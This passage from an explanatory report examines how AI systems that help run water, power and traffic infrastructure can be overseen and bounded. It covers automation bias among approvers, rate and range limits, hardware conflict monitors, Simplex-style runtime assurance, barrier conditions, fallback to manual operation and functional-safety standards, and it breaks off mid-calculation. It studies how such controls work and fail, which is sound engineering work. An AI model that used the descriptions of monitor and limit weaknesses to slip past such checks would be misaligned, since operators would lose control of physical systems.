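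A chemical plant is a closer match to a waterworks. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) compared 47 participants, some with AI advice and some without, on the formaldehyde simulator. The AI group reacted faster and reported less workload, and the final consequences for the plant were nearly the same. But the AI group scored lower on situational awareness, which means understanding what is happening and what will happen next. Eye tracking showed that they looked more at the AI's suggestions and less at the written procedures. Abbas and colleagues treated the advice as optimal, so the experiment did not test how lower awareness affects the outcome when the advice is wrong.

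Much of the positive evidence on operator aids has the same limit. Abbas and colleagues also describe a nuclear study in which a support system reduced errors by 25% among 32 graduate students. An average like that can hide cases in which the aid caused the error.

### How far these results carry over

Students may be worse approvers than professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it tested experts on tasks from their own work. Among the other nine, the studies that also tested experts this way found much weaker bias, while several others used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission says its researchers addressed this gap by running large experiments with novices and then checking the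 findings with formerly licensed operators on a full-scale simulator.

Experience can also make an approver worse over time, and most trials can't detect this. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice, 149 of them medical. Only 51 dealt with how people change with continued use. Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring several effects separately. The immediate effect is the change when someone first gets the aid. The habituation effect is the further change after long use, and the two add up to the overall effect. The skilling effect compares people who lose the aid after long use with people who never had it.

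Suppose, with invented numbers, that operators make 89% of decisions correctly unaided, 93% in their first week with an aid and 91% after a year. If the aid then fails, they make 85% correctly. The immediate effect is +4 points, the habituation effect is −2, the overall effect is +2 and the skilling effect is −4. A one-week trial would measure only the 4-point gain. Wang and Baiocchi would estimate the other effects by having people start and stop using the aid at different times, which a utility with several shift teams could do in a simulator.

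Better evidence on infrastructure may come from AI4REALNET, an EU project on power grids, railways and air traffic. By September 2025 it had defined 62 measures and 12 scenarios for testing AI, along with protocols for measuring operators' workload and trust, according to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*.

### Two hundred approvals in a shift

Workload changes the value of human approval. Suppose, for illustration, that software makes 200 proposals in an eight-hour shift, 1% of them are wrong, and the operator catches 70% of the wrong ones. That is 2 wrong proposals per shift, of which $2 \times 0.3 = 0.6$ get through on average.

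Now suppose the operator reviews only the 10 most serious proposals, catches 95% of the errors among them, and lets the software carry out the other 190 without approval. The table assumes that serious proposals are wrong as often as routine ones.

| Per shift | Approve all 200 | Approve the 10 most serious |
|---|---|---|
| Time available for each approval | 2.4 minutes | 48 minutes |
| Wrong proposals the operator sees | 2 | 0.1 |
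| Serious wrong actions that go ahead | 0.03 | 0.005 |
| Routine wrong actions that go ahead | 0.57 | 1.9 |

With three shifts a day, requiring approval only for serious proposals cuts serious wrong actions from about 33 a year to five or six. But if nothing else stops the 1.9 routine errors per shift that the operator no longer reviews, the total number of wrong actions more than triples. The change is then worthwhile only if a serious error does at least 53 times as much harm as a routine one. If automatic limits stop 70% of the routine errors, as the operator did, serious errors fall without any increase in routine ones.

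The benefit depends on sorting the proposals correctly. A fixed rule, such as "every command to an overflow gate needs approval", is safer than letting the AI rate its own proposals, because an AI that misjudges a plan may also misjudge how serious it is.

The calculation also leaves out good proposals that the operator refuses. In the experiment by Strickland and colleagues, people went against correct advice in 6% of cases. At that rate an operator would refuse 12 of the 198 good proposals in a shift. Signal detection theory, which *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies to AI advice, separates a person's ability to tell good from bad from their general readiness to say no. Ability is

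$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $H$ is the share of wrong proposals refused, $F$ is the share of good proposals refused, and $z$ converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution. An operator who refuses 70% of wrong proposals and 6% of good ones has a $d'$ of about 2.1. If a manager merely tells this operator to be stricter, $d'$ stays the same. Catching 85% of errors would then mean refusing 15% of good proposals, and catching 95% would mean refusing a third of them. The 95% in the table therefore has to come from more time and better information.

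The operator who approves everything sees two errors a shift, while the one who approves ten proposals sees one every ten shifts. Bainbridge's argument implies that the second operator may stop looking for errors because they are so rare, and the catch rate could then fall well below 95%.

### Can approval make a bad system look safe?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that they can do harm. The evidence suggests that people can't do the checking these policies expect of them. Green argued that the policies therefore legitimise faulty algorithms, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. A city could justify buying a poorly tested sewer controller in the same way.

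Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that using it is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. He then wants the public to be able to review that case. He does not conclude that the software should act alone.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for an automated system's failure, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the operator protects the system's reputation and the people who designed it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447. In the invented control room above, investigators would find an operator's name beside every wrong action, even though the job allowed 2.4 minutes for each decision.

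Green's first step, the claim that oversight fails, may be too pessimistic for trained operators. The experts in the 2025 survey showed little or no automation bias, and PNNL's engineering staff usually improved on the AI's plans. Even a person who catches only 70% of errors removes most of them. But this doesn't answer Green's second step, because a utility can still cite partly effective approval instead of testing its software properly.

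A different objection to Elish's argument is that blame can be useful because people check more carefully when they have to answer for the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does list accountability among the factors that appear to affect automation bias. But an operator without enough time and information to refuse a proposal can't respond to that pressure, so accountability mostly determines who gets punished.

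*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) criticises this whole debate for focusing on the operator rather than on whether the people affected by a decision can understand and question it. For a flood system, people should consider this when they set its objectives and limits.

Green's worry seems justified for digital twins. *Beyond Compliance* (2026), a review of 33 studies, finds that governance of digital twins consists mostly of procedures and lacks established routines for questioning a twin's assumptions. Green's remedy is practical for twins because, before relying on approvers, an operator can measure their catch rates in a simulator. Warning people is not enough. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that the EU's AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. But participants in the study by Strickland and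 colleagues received a warning and a financial incentive, and they still accepted 27% of the wrong advice.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The argument for requiring fewer approvals is strong, but there is little direct measurement to support it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that people start rubber-stamping when they have to approve too many actions. It recommends individual approval only for actions that exceed a certain value or involve vulnerable people, with monitoring and periodic review for the rest.

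Among the changes to the screen, showing truly independent readings has the best experimental support. In the study by Bowden and colleagues, highlighting helped people notice that other software had failed when the highlighting itself was reliable, but it did harm when both failed together. A sewer operator should therefore see the twin's estimate next to a level from a gauge that the twin doesn't use.

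*Trusting the Tool* summarises research that found less over-reliance on AI when operators were asked for their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer. The research comes from general studies of AI-assisted decisions, not control rooms. Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, who writes about safety reviews of nuclear plants, argues that reviewers who routinely see AI output first gradually change how they work and find the change hard to notice. His argument is a reason to expect a similar benefit in control rooms. The method takes time, so it suits ten serious decisions a shift much better than 200.

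Explanations are less dependable. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. *Trusting the Tool* adds, however, that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem alone. A water balance with three numbers the operator can add up is therefore more useful than a fluent paragraph about why the plan is good.

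Some designers replace the single recommendation with several options. GridOptions, a tool for relieving overloaded power lines, shows evidence for and against a range of actions. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, call it the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room and say that this approach reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance. The reasoning is sound, because an operator has to compare the options instead of just clicking "accept". Showing a range for the forecast would also help, because operators could see when two options are too close to separate. But more information can also lead people to stop using the AI, as some of Amazu's participants did when they saw its suggestions beside the written procedures and thought that the two conflicted.

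Approvers need time to decide because people rely on advice most when they can't check it. Some participants in Amazu's study turned to the AI only when they realised they had no time to follow the full procedure. Software can give approvers more time by requesting decisions early, for example by requesting a provisional decision when a storm is six hours away and a short confirmation later.

At DB InfraGO, which runs Germany's rail network, dispatchers accept or reject the AI's recommendations and then phone the signaller who sets the switches and signals, according to Railway Gazette International's *DB InfraGO embraces artifical intelligence to support train dispatchers*. The company plans to replace the calls with a digital workflow. This will save time, but the calls can also be a safeguard because they let the signaller question a decision. The new workflow should keep an easy way to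 do that.

The most direct way to deal with the rarity of real mistakes is to plant test errors. Airports already do this by adding images of fake weapons to X-ray scans of luggage. In a control room, the governance layer would occasionally insert a wrong proposal and block it even if the operator approved it. This would give operators a reason to keep looking and would measure their catch rate. If an operator caught 14 of 20 planted errors, the measured rate would be 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at least 95%, the operator would have to catch 59 in a row. At one real error every ten shifts, it would take years to collect that many.

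Operators may resent planted errors, or learn to recognise them without getting better at finding real ones. Planted errors would also waste operators' attention during an emergency, so the layer should stop planting them when alarms rise. It is a reasonable guess that the method would be useful in infrastructure control rooms, but nobody has tested it there.

Bainbridge's argument implies that operators need regular manual practice, and PNNL is developing ways to measure whether training works. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) describes a 12-hour critical-thinking course for grid operators, with simulated events before and after the lessons. Researchers record which displays an operator opens after an event and compare them with the best sequence. The score is the number of correct steps divided by the total of correct, extra and missing steps. An operator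 who takes four of five necessary steps and one unnecessary step scores 4/6, or 67%.

A utility could use the same score to check whether operators are losing skill, by having each one run a simulated storm twice a year with the AI switched off. If the scores fall from one year to the next, the operators need more practice before anyone relies on them to take over from the AI.

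## How can execution be limited so that a wrong decision does little harm?

Even a good approver misses some wrong proposals, and nobody reviews the actions software takes alone. Engineers therefore also limit how much harm any single command can do. Bounded execution means carrying out actions only within limits that people set in advance on their type, size, speed, number and duration. These limits keep the system inside its safety envelope, the set of physical states and settings in which it may operate.

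The worst case is easy to estimate when limits cover both the size of a change and how long it can last. Suppose an AI may change a pumping rate by at most 0.5 m³ per second, and a monitor detects and reverses any mistake within 20 minutes. One wrong command can misdirect at most 0.5 × 1,200 = 600 m³. Halving either the permitted change or the time taken to reverse it halves that volume. The estimate doesn't depend on how often the AI is wrong, which is often unknown.

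### Limits on settings, speed and time

The simplest limit is read-only access. CISA and its partner agencies recommend designs in which the OT network pushes data out to the AI, and the AI has no persistent connection back into the network. A wrong forecast can then affect a pump only if a person acts on it. The drawback is that the software can only inform or recommend.

Software that can write to the control system should only be able to set values within a permitted range. The PLC at a sewage basin might accept set points between 1.0 and 3.0 metres and reject all others. The PLC or the governance layer should enforce this limit, since the AI shouldn't check its own proposals. A set point within the range can still be dangerous at the wrong time. For example, the basin can safely be held at 3.0 metres in a dry week, but not an hour before a storm.

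Limits on how fast and how often the AI can act give people time to notice a wrong decision. If the set point may move by only 10 cm every ten minutes, the AI needs 200 minutes to move it across its full range. A cap on pump starts per hour protects the motors, which overheat if they start too often. A software step budget like the Greek twin's wouldn't protect them, since it counts tool calls rather than pump starts. But a rate limit also slows corrections, so it should be stricter in the dangerous direction. Here the AI could speed the pumps up at once, provided the treatment plant can take the flow, but slow them down only gradually.

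Each set point from the AI can be given a time limit, so that an outdated setting does not stay in force long after a connection is lost. If the network fails just after the AI has slowed a pump for a dry afternoon, the pump could otherwise keep that setting into an evening storm. With a 30-minute limit, the pump's programmable logic controller (PLC) drops the AI's set point if it isn't renewed in that time and returns to its own control rule.

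New software versions need limits too. CISA's sequence runs a new version first on test equipment, then on realistic systems that are not in service, with real hardware attached, and finally in live operation. An operator with 100 pumping stations could go live at one station first, so that the first failure hits one neighbourhood instead of the whole city. But a month without a failure at one station is weak evidence that the version is safe. If a fault shows up once in 1,000 station-days, a 30-day trial has a 3% chance of revealing it at one station and a 78% chance at 50 stations.

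Rollback means returning to the previous version and settings after a problem. CISA advises operators to keep a record of a known good state for this purpose. Rollback restores the software but does not undo changes already made to the river. It can also cause harm if it brings back last week's dry-weather set points during a storm, so the operator should restore the old version and then let it calculate new set points from current readings.

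### The conflict monitor in a traffic-signal cabinet

All these limits are software, and a software fault or an intruder could remove them. A hardware interlock is a physical device that blocks a dangerous state whatever the software commands. In the United States, for example, the roadside cabinet at a signalled junction contains a controller, which times the lights, and a separate conflict monitor, which checks that crossing streams of traffic never get a green light at the same time.

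The monitor measures the voltage at the terminals that feed the lamps, so it detects what the lamps receive rather than what the controller commanded. The TS 1 standard from the US electrical manufacturers' association (NEMA, 1989) requires the monitor to trip if conflicting signals are on together for 450 milliseconds, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels about 6 metres. The monitor must not trip if the signals overlap for less than 200 milliseconds, so that a brief electrical overlap does not shut down a healthy junction. It also trips if a signal head goes completely dark for a second.

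A technician solders wires onto a removable card to set which movements the monitor allows to run together. The monitor treats any pair without a wire as conflicting. NEMA's example for a junction with eight movements has 28 possible pairs, of which wires permit eight. An AI that sends new timings from a cloud server can't change the wiring, so even a badly wrong timing plan can't make the monitor permit another pair.

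When the monitor trips, a separate flasher switches the junction to flashing lights. The Texas transport department's *Flashing Operation* (TxDOT) recommends all-red flashing after a malfunction, so that every driver has to stop before crossing. The design also covers failures of the safeguard itself. NEMA requires the junction to flash if anyone disconnects the monitor. California's *Flashing Operation of Traffic Control Signals* (Caltrans, 2026) requires the flashing to continue even if the controller, the monitor or both are removed. Washington State's transport department has a procedure for removing the monitor supplied with a cabinet and testing it with simulated conflicts (WSDOT, 2024).

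The monitor is reliable partly because it checks so little. It doesn't detect a plan that makes pedestrians wait four minutes or backs traffic up onto a motorway, so the softer limits or an engineer must prevent those failures.

### Runtime assurance

Conflicting green lights can be seen as soon as they occur, but a basin is harder to protect because it may be too late to act by the time the water reaches the top. Runtime assurance addresses this by checking the consequences of each command while the system runs. In the best-known version, the Simplex design, an untrusted controller normally runs the system while a simple monitor watches it. A trusted backup takes over when the monitor's switching rule requires it.

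The untrusted controller can be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a hard turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its collision avoidance system calculated that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, then levelled the wings and pulled up without needing to identify the cause of the dive.

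Runtime assurance suits AI because engineers have to verify the monitor and the backup, which are much simpler than a neural network, and don't have to repeat that work each time the supplier updates the AI. Hobbs and colleagues add that runtime assurance should increase confidence in a controller, not excuse the use of an untested one.

The switching rule has to look ahead. Take an invented basin that must stay below 4.0 metres and now stands at 3.5. In every ten-minute step, a storm adds 0.15 metres, and the pumps at full power remove 0.10. The storm will last at most nine more steps. The AI proposes to leave the pumps off for one step to save electricity, which would bring the level to 3.65 metres, well below the limit. The monitor then calculates what the backup, full pumping, could still achieve:

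$$3.65 + 8 \times (0.15 - 0.10) = 4.05 \text{ m}.$$

The basin would overflow, so the monitor rejects the proposal and starts the backup now. The level then peaks at 3.5 + 9 × 0.05 = 3.95 metres.

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the states that satisfy a limit now from the smaller set of states from which the system can keep satisfying it. A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything, but it can't stop in time, so it is only in the larger set. The monitor has to keep the system in the smaller set.

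The backup is the difficult part because engineers have to prove that it works from every state in which it might take over. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) replaces this advance proof with checks during operation. A utility could then use predictive control as its backup, although each step would require more computing. For one basin, full pumping is good enough and much easier to verify.

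### The barrier condition

Switching to a backup is abrupt. A gentler method lets the AI keep control and corrects its commands only as far as necessary. It uses a function $h$ that measures the remaining margin, here 4.0 metres minus the water level. The system is inside its envelope as long as $h$ is zero or more. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives the usual condition for a system that acts in steps:

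$$h(k+1) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(k), \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1.$$

The condition lets the margin $h$ shrink by at most a fraction $\gamma$ in each step. A small $\gamma$ makes the system slow down early, while $\gamma = 1$ lets it use up the whole margin in one step. As *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) shows, applying the condition $k$ times gives $h(k) \ge (1-\gamma)^k h(0)$, so the margin never becomes negative if it didn't start negative.

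At a water level of 3.5 metres, the basin has a margin of 0.5 metres. With $\gamma = 0.2$, at least 0.4 metres must remain after the next step, so the level may rise by at most 0.1 metres. The inflow alone would add 0.15 metres, so the pumps must remove at least 0.05 metres. If the AI proposes to remove 0.02 metres, the filter raises this to 0.05, but it does not change a proposal to remove 0.08. The table continues the calculation with the pumps removing only the required minimum at each step.

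| Step | Level at start | Permitted rise | Pumps must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 m | 0.100 m | 0.050 m |
| 2 | 3.60 m | 0.080 m | 0.070 m |
| 3 | 3.68 m | 0.064 m | 0.086 m |
| 4 | 3.74 m | 0.051 m | 0.099 m |
| 5 | 3.80 m | 0.041 m | 0.109 m |

The required pumping approaches the inflow of 0.15 metres per step, and the level approaches 4.0 metres without reaching it. Engineers can also build the condition into model predictive control, as *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function* (2020) does, so that the optimiser searches only plans that satisfy the condition.

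### When the pumps are too small or the gauge is wrong

If the pumps can remove only 0.10 metres per step, the table's figures become impossible at step 5, where the pumps would have to remove 0.109 metres. From then on they run at full power, but the level still rises 0.05 metres per step and the basin overflows in step 9. In the same storm, the Simplex monitor prevented an overflow with 5 cm to spare. The filter let the AI pump too little early on, when more pumping could still have kept the basin from overflowing.

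The mathematics is not at fault. The definition requires that some available action satisfies the condition at every level inside the envelope, and with these pumps none does above 3.75 metres. The repair is to define the margin by what the pumps can still achieve. With $N$ steps of storm left, the basin needs 0.05 metres of free height for each, so

$$h = 4.0 - \text{level} - 0.05N.$$

At 3.5 metres with nine steps to go, $h$ is only 0.05 metres. The pumps must then remove at least 0.09 metres in the first step, and the required removal never exceeds their capacity. If the storm had 12 steps to run, $h$ would be negative from the start. The water would eventually exceed the basin's limit even though it started half a metre below it, and only emptying the basin earlier could have prevented this.

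A gauge that reads low can let the water rise past the limit even when the filter works correctly. Suppose the gauge shows 3.5 metres when the water is at 3.7, and the pumps are large enough. After five steps, the screen shows 3.84 metres, but the real level is 4.04. Subtracting the largest plausible gauge error from the margin prevents this, but leaves 20 cm of storage unused. This allowance doesn't help if the gauge is stuck at 3.5 metres, because the margin on the screen never shrinks and the filter permits another 10 cm in every step. The basin needs a second instrument that doesn't share the fault, such as a float switch wired directly to the pumps. For the same reason, the conflict monitor measures lamp voltages instead of reading the controller's commands.

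Hobbs and colleagues note that guarantees derived from a model no longer hold when the real system differs significantly from it. Timing is one common difference. If a pump takes a full step to start, the basin rises by 0.15 metres before the correction has any effect. The level can also peak between two checks. *Control Barrier Functions for Cyber-Physical Systems and Applications to NMPC* (2021) handles this by bounding how much the system could change during a step and keeping that much extra margin. The pump wear described earlier is another difference, and no filter can detect it if nobody measures the flow.

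### Data-centre cooling, and the cost of tight limits

The best-known example of an AI moving from recommending actions to taking them itself, within limits, is the control of cooling in Google's data centres. In 2016 Google's AI company DeepMind reported that machine learning had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. The system recommended settings, and operators applied them. According to DeepMind's 2018 account, operators found this took too much effort, so the company let the software control the cooling directly under the operators' supervision.

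Every five minutes, Google's data-centre AI took readings from thousands of sensors and chose the settings with the lowest predicted energy use. It discarded actions if its predictions about them were too uncertain. Google checked the remaining instructions in the cloud against constraints the operators had written, and the local control system at the data centre then checked them against its own limits. Operators could end AI control at any time, and conventional rules then took over.

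Tight limits may remove the reason for using AI, which is to find actions that a cautious engineer would not have tried. By its own account, DeepMind deliberately kept the limits narrow and accepted smaller savings in return. Even so, savings rose from about 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months, as the system learned from more data. The limits seem to have left most of the practical benefit within reach, but without a trial under wider limits nobody can say how much they reduced the savings.

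Later results also show energy savings, but smaller ones. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) describes live trials of a related system at two other facilities. It saved about 9% and 13%, and satisfying the operating constraints was one of the main difficulties. Meta reported in 2024 that a controller trained in simulation had cut the energy use of supply fans by 20% in a pilot. Cooling is a relatively easy test, however, because buildings warm up slowly, sensors are plentiful, and the same company often owns the equipment and software and bears any losses.

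Whether limiting the AI's control of sewer pumps causes harm depends on the storm. In the hypothetical tunnel described earlier, pumping at the full 3 m³ per second for two hours before the rain prevented a spill. Suppose the AI may pump at no more than 1.5 m³ per second on its own, while the ordinary controls still pump at the full rate once the rain arrives.

| Storm | Spill without early pumping | Spill with limited early pumping | Spill with full early pumping |
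|---|---|---|---|
| Three hours | 2,400 m³ | 0 | 0 |
| Four hours | 13,200 m³ | 9,600 m³ | 0 |

The limit does not reduce the benefit in the three-hour storm, but it removes nearly three quarters of it in the four-hour storm. The objection is therefore weak for everyday operation but serious for the rare events that cause most of the damage. It would be sensible to keep the tight limit on what the software does alone and let it request an operator's approval to exceed that limit before a large storm.

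### What takes over when the AI stops

Fallback is the simpler automation or manual operation that takes over when someone switches the AI off, or when it fails or goes outside its limits. For many factory machines the safe fallback is to stop, but water keeps flowing in a city when the pumps stop. The tunnel described above would then fill in a little over eight hours in dry weather and in 83 minutes at storm inflow. Switching traffic lights to flashing red is safe at one junction, but doing it at every junction in the centre at rush hour would trap ambulances in the queues. John Strand, who owns a security company, says in The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security* (2026) that many old systems can't go offline without disrupting power, water or healthcare.

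CISA therefore asks for mechanisms that revert to conventional automation or manual operation, with thresholds that operators set beforehand. In a sewer, the first fallback is the PLC's own rule, which starts each pump at a fixed water level and needs neither the twin nor the network. This rule must work from whatever state the AI leaves. For example, an AI may let a basin fill to 3.7 metres because it plans to empty the basin in an hour. If the AI fails before then, the local rule takes over with 30 cm of room left. So the AI's limits should exclude any state from which the fallback couldn't recover, even if the AI could.

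An AI system should enter its fallback automatically, but leaving it after an unexplained fault should require a person. NEMA's monitor follows this pattern. After a conflict, it stays tripped until someone resets it, even if the power is cut. Under the standard, the remote reset input is meant only for automatic testing, so in practice a technician has to open the cabinet and press a button. After a simple power interruption, the junction flashes for a few seconds and restarts by itself.

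Caltrans also prescribes the order of the lights when a junction leaves all-red flashing. The flashing red becomes steady red, preferably for at least six seconds, and then the main street gets green. An AI sewer controller needs a similar sequence for taking over from the fallback. It should start at the pumps' current speeds, so that they don't change suddenly. It should also wait until the gauges agree and the water level has stayed low for some time, because otherwise control can switch between the AI and the fallback every few minutes.

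If the central control system fails too, people have to run the equipment by hand, and few organisations are sure they can. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026 by the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, calls for US policy on AI security to make resilience a central aim. It cites a survey of 696 practitioners by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which only 15% of respondents could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that another 34% said they were partially capable and 40% didn't know.

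A 48-hour test is not demanding, because ransomware shutdowns often last longer. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) reports that 31% of the ransomware incidents in the survey shut down a facility or system for eight to 30 days, and 11% did so for one to three months. In a separate, smaller survey, every security executive who answered expected production to continue if the company's office IT were fully compromised, but practitioners would be the ones operating the valves. The two surveys used different questions, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

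The answers are self-assessments, and several of the survey's sponsors sell monitoring tools for industrial networks. The question also concerned the loss of all central control, which is much worse than losing only the AI while local controllers still work. A city that switches off its AI would normally fall back one level, not to manual valves. Still, these caveats don't easily account for the 40% who answered "don't know". An earlier SANS survey, from 2023, found that 56% had a documented and exercised plan for running in a reduced or manual mode during a cyber incident, but having such a plan evidently doesn't mean knowing that it would last two days.

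Hinton reports that only 29% of organisations test their resilience plans at least once a year, and 16% have never formally tested them. Staffing may be the tighter constraint, since 68% said that losing one or two key people would delay their response or put it at severe risk. A utility that adds AI can start by running one shift a month on the local rules alone, then work up to a weekend in which crews run a few stations by hand. If it has 60 stations but only enough people to staff 12, it needs to choose those 12 before a storm.

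## What evidence shows that such a system is safe enough?

Each safeguard described so far can fail: approvers miss errors, limits depend on gauges that can stick, and many utilities don't know how long they could run their equipment by hand. Safety assurance is the evidence and argument that a system is nevertheless acceptably safe for a stated use. When AI helps to run infrastructure, the most convincing evidence usually concerns the simple equipment around the AI, such as a float switch, because a technician can test it hundreds of times. Nobody can run enough tests to show that a complex model almost never proposes something dangerous.

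### Functional safety

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective equipment working when it is needed. A float switch in a sewage basin performs a safety function if it runs the pumps at full power once the water gets too high. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electrical and programmable safety systems. Its order of priorities is summarised in the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). Engineers should first design the hazard out, for example by making a basin's outlet too narrow for any software error to flood the street below. They should then add protective devices, and only after that rely on information for users.

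A related standard, IEC 61511, applies the same approach to refineries, chemical works and similar plants, and is probably the closest model for a sewage works. IEC's *Functional safety* (2026) contains all the current parts of IEC 61511.

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). For a function that is rarely needed, such as the float switch, SIL 1 means it fails less than once in every 10 times it is needed. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so a SIL 4 function must fail less than once in every 10,000 times.

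These probabilities suit hardware that wears out at random, but a software fault produces the same wrong result whenever the same conditions recur. The standard therefore also prescribes how to specify, write, review and test the software, with stricter methods at higher levels.

Machine learning doesn't fit this process well. As TR 5469 explains, training data takes the place of a written specification, so a reviewer can't trace each behaviour back to a requirement. Engineers also can't separate one safety measure from another inside the model. Adding training examples to improve its response to storms may worsen its response to a broken pump.

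### Finding the hazards

Engineers have to work out what could go wrong before they can calculate a risk. Older methods mostly start from component failures. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from control actions, because an accident can happen even when every component works as designed.

The analysts list the losses they want to prevent, draw a diagram of who or what controls what, and then ask how each control action could cause harm. For the command "run the pumps at full speed", STPA gives them four possibilities to consider:

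- nobody gives the command, and the basin overflows in a storm;
- the software gives it when the treatment plant is already full;
- it comes too late, or before a downstream gate has opened;
- it stays in force too long, and the pumps run dry.

The last step is to find out why each of these might happen. STPA assumes that every controller, human or machine, acts on its own model of the process. Here the twin is the AI's model, and the operator's model comes largely from the twin's screen. The diagram therefore shows that one bad gauge can mislead both, which an analyst listing component failures could easily miss.

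STPA gives no probabilities, so a utility planning dozens of AI uses still has to decide which ones to examine most closely. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US government's Idaho National Laboratory, ranks uses of AI in power grids by the consequences of failure. The criteria include the size and length of an outage, the danger to life, whether equipment can still be trusted, and how hard the system becomes to understand. The report also ranks the possible consequences of not using AI.

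| Use of AI | Consequence if the AI goes wrong | Consequence of not using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting maintenance needs | Lowest | Low |
| Finding faults on the grid | Moderate to high | High |
| Controlling the grid autonomously | Highest | Moderate |

On these rankings, finding faults is a better place to start than autonomous control because it offers more benefit at less risk. However, the rankings are judgements of severity and include no estimate of likelihood. The column on AI going wrong also covers types of attack, such as false sensor data and tampered training, so it may miss failures that don't involve an attacker. Stewart and colleagues warn that the same use could rank differently at another utility.

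### Where AI fits in the safety standards

Some functional safety standards forbid AI, and the established ones don't deal with it. TR 5469 fills part of this gap by sorting AI in two ways. Usage levels describe how close the AI is to a safety function:

- A: the AI is part of the safety-related system, either making decisions (A1) or only supporting them, for example with diagnostics (A2);
- B: engineers use the AI only to develop that system;
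- C: the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly;
- D: the AI can't affect the safety function, because engineers have separated the two and controlled the AI's behaviour.

Technology classes describe how well engineers can check the AI. Existing standards are enough for class I. Class II needs extra methods, such as more testing. For class III, no known set of methods reduces the risk enough. The report puts deep learning models mostly in class II or III, and a large language model is probably class III for now.

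Suppose an AI sets the pump speeds in a basin that also has a float switch. The AI isn't part of the safety function, but it can make the switch act more often by letting the water rise more often. TR 5469 gives this kind of effect as its example of level C. The report has no adequate method for class III at level C, so a float switch alone isn't enough to show that the system is safe if a language model sets the pump speeds. The utility would have to reach level D, perhaps by limiting the AI's commands and designing the switch to act as often as those limits could require.

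AI that keeps learning while in use is also confined to level D. At the other levels, the classification assumes that training ends before the system goes into service, because a model that keeps learning gradually moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested.

TR 5469 describes methods but sets no requirements for suppliers. ISO and IEC are developing a successor, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, describes Part 1 as requirements to be used alongside the existing functional safety standards. Part 3, which contains the examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

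A third edition of IEC 61508 is also expected in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, and the second edition applies until then. The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* covers class I software directly and class II software only in combination with TS 22440. It excludes class III software, but the standard's safety integrity levels can still apply to the hardware that runs that software.

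### Adding up the layers of protection

A protection layer is an independent safeguard that can stop a fault from becoming an accident. Layers-of-protection analysis, a method from the chemical industry, estimates how often a fault gets past all the layers. Engineers multiply the yearly number of faults by each layer's probability of failure.

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI proposes one dangerous setting a year. Human approval fails one time in 10, the safety envelope fails one time in 100, and an independent shutdown also fails one time in 100. The accident rate is then

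$$1 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.00001 \text{ per year},$$

or one accident in 100,000 years. This multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. The next table shows what happens when a faulty sensor caused the dangerous setting and other layers rely on the same sensor.

| What the layers rely on | Accidents per year | One accident in |
|---|---|---|
| Each layer has its own information | 1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 100,000 years |
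| The approver sees only the twin's faulty display | 1 × 1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 10,000 years |
| The envelope also reads the faulty sensor | 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.01 | 100 years |

In practice only some dangerous settings would come from the shared sensor. If it causes one in 10 of them, the rate is

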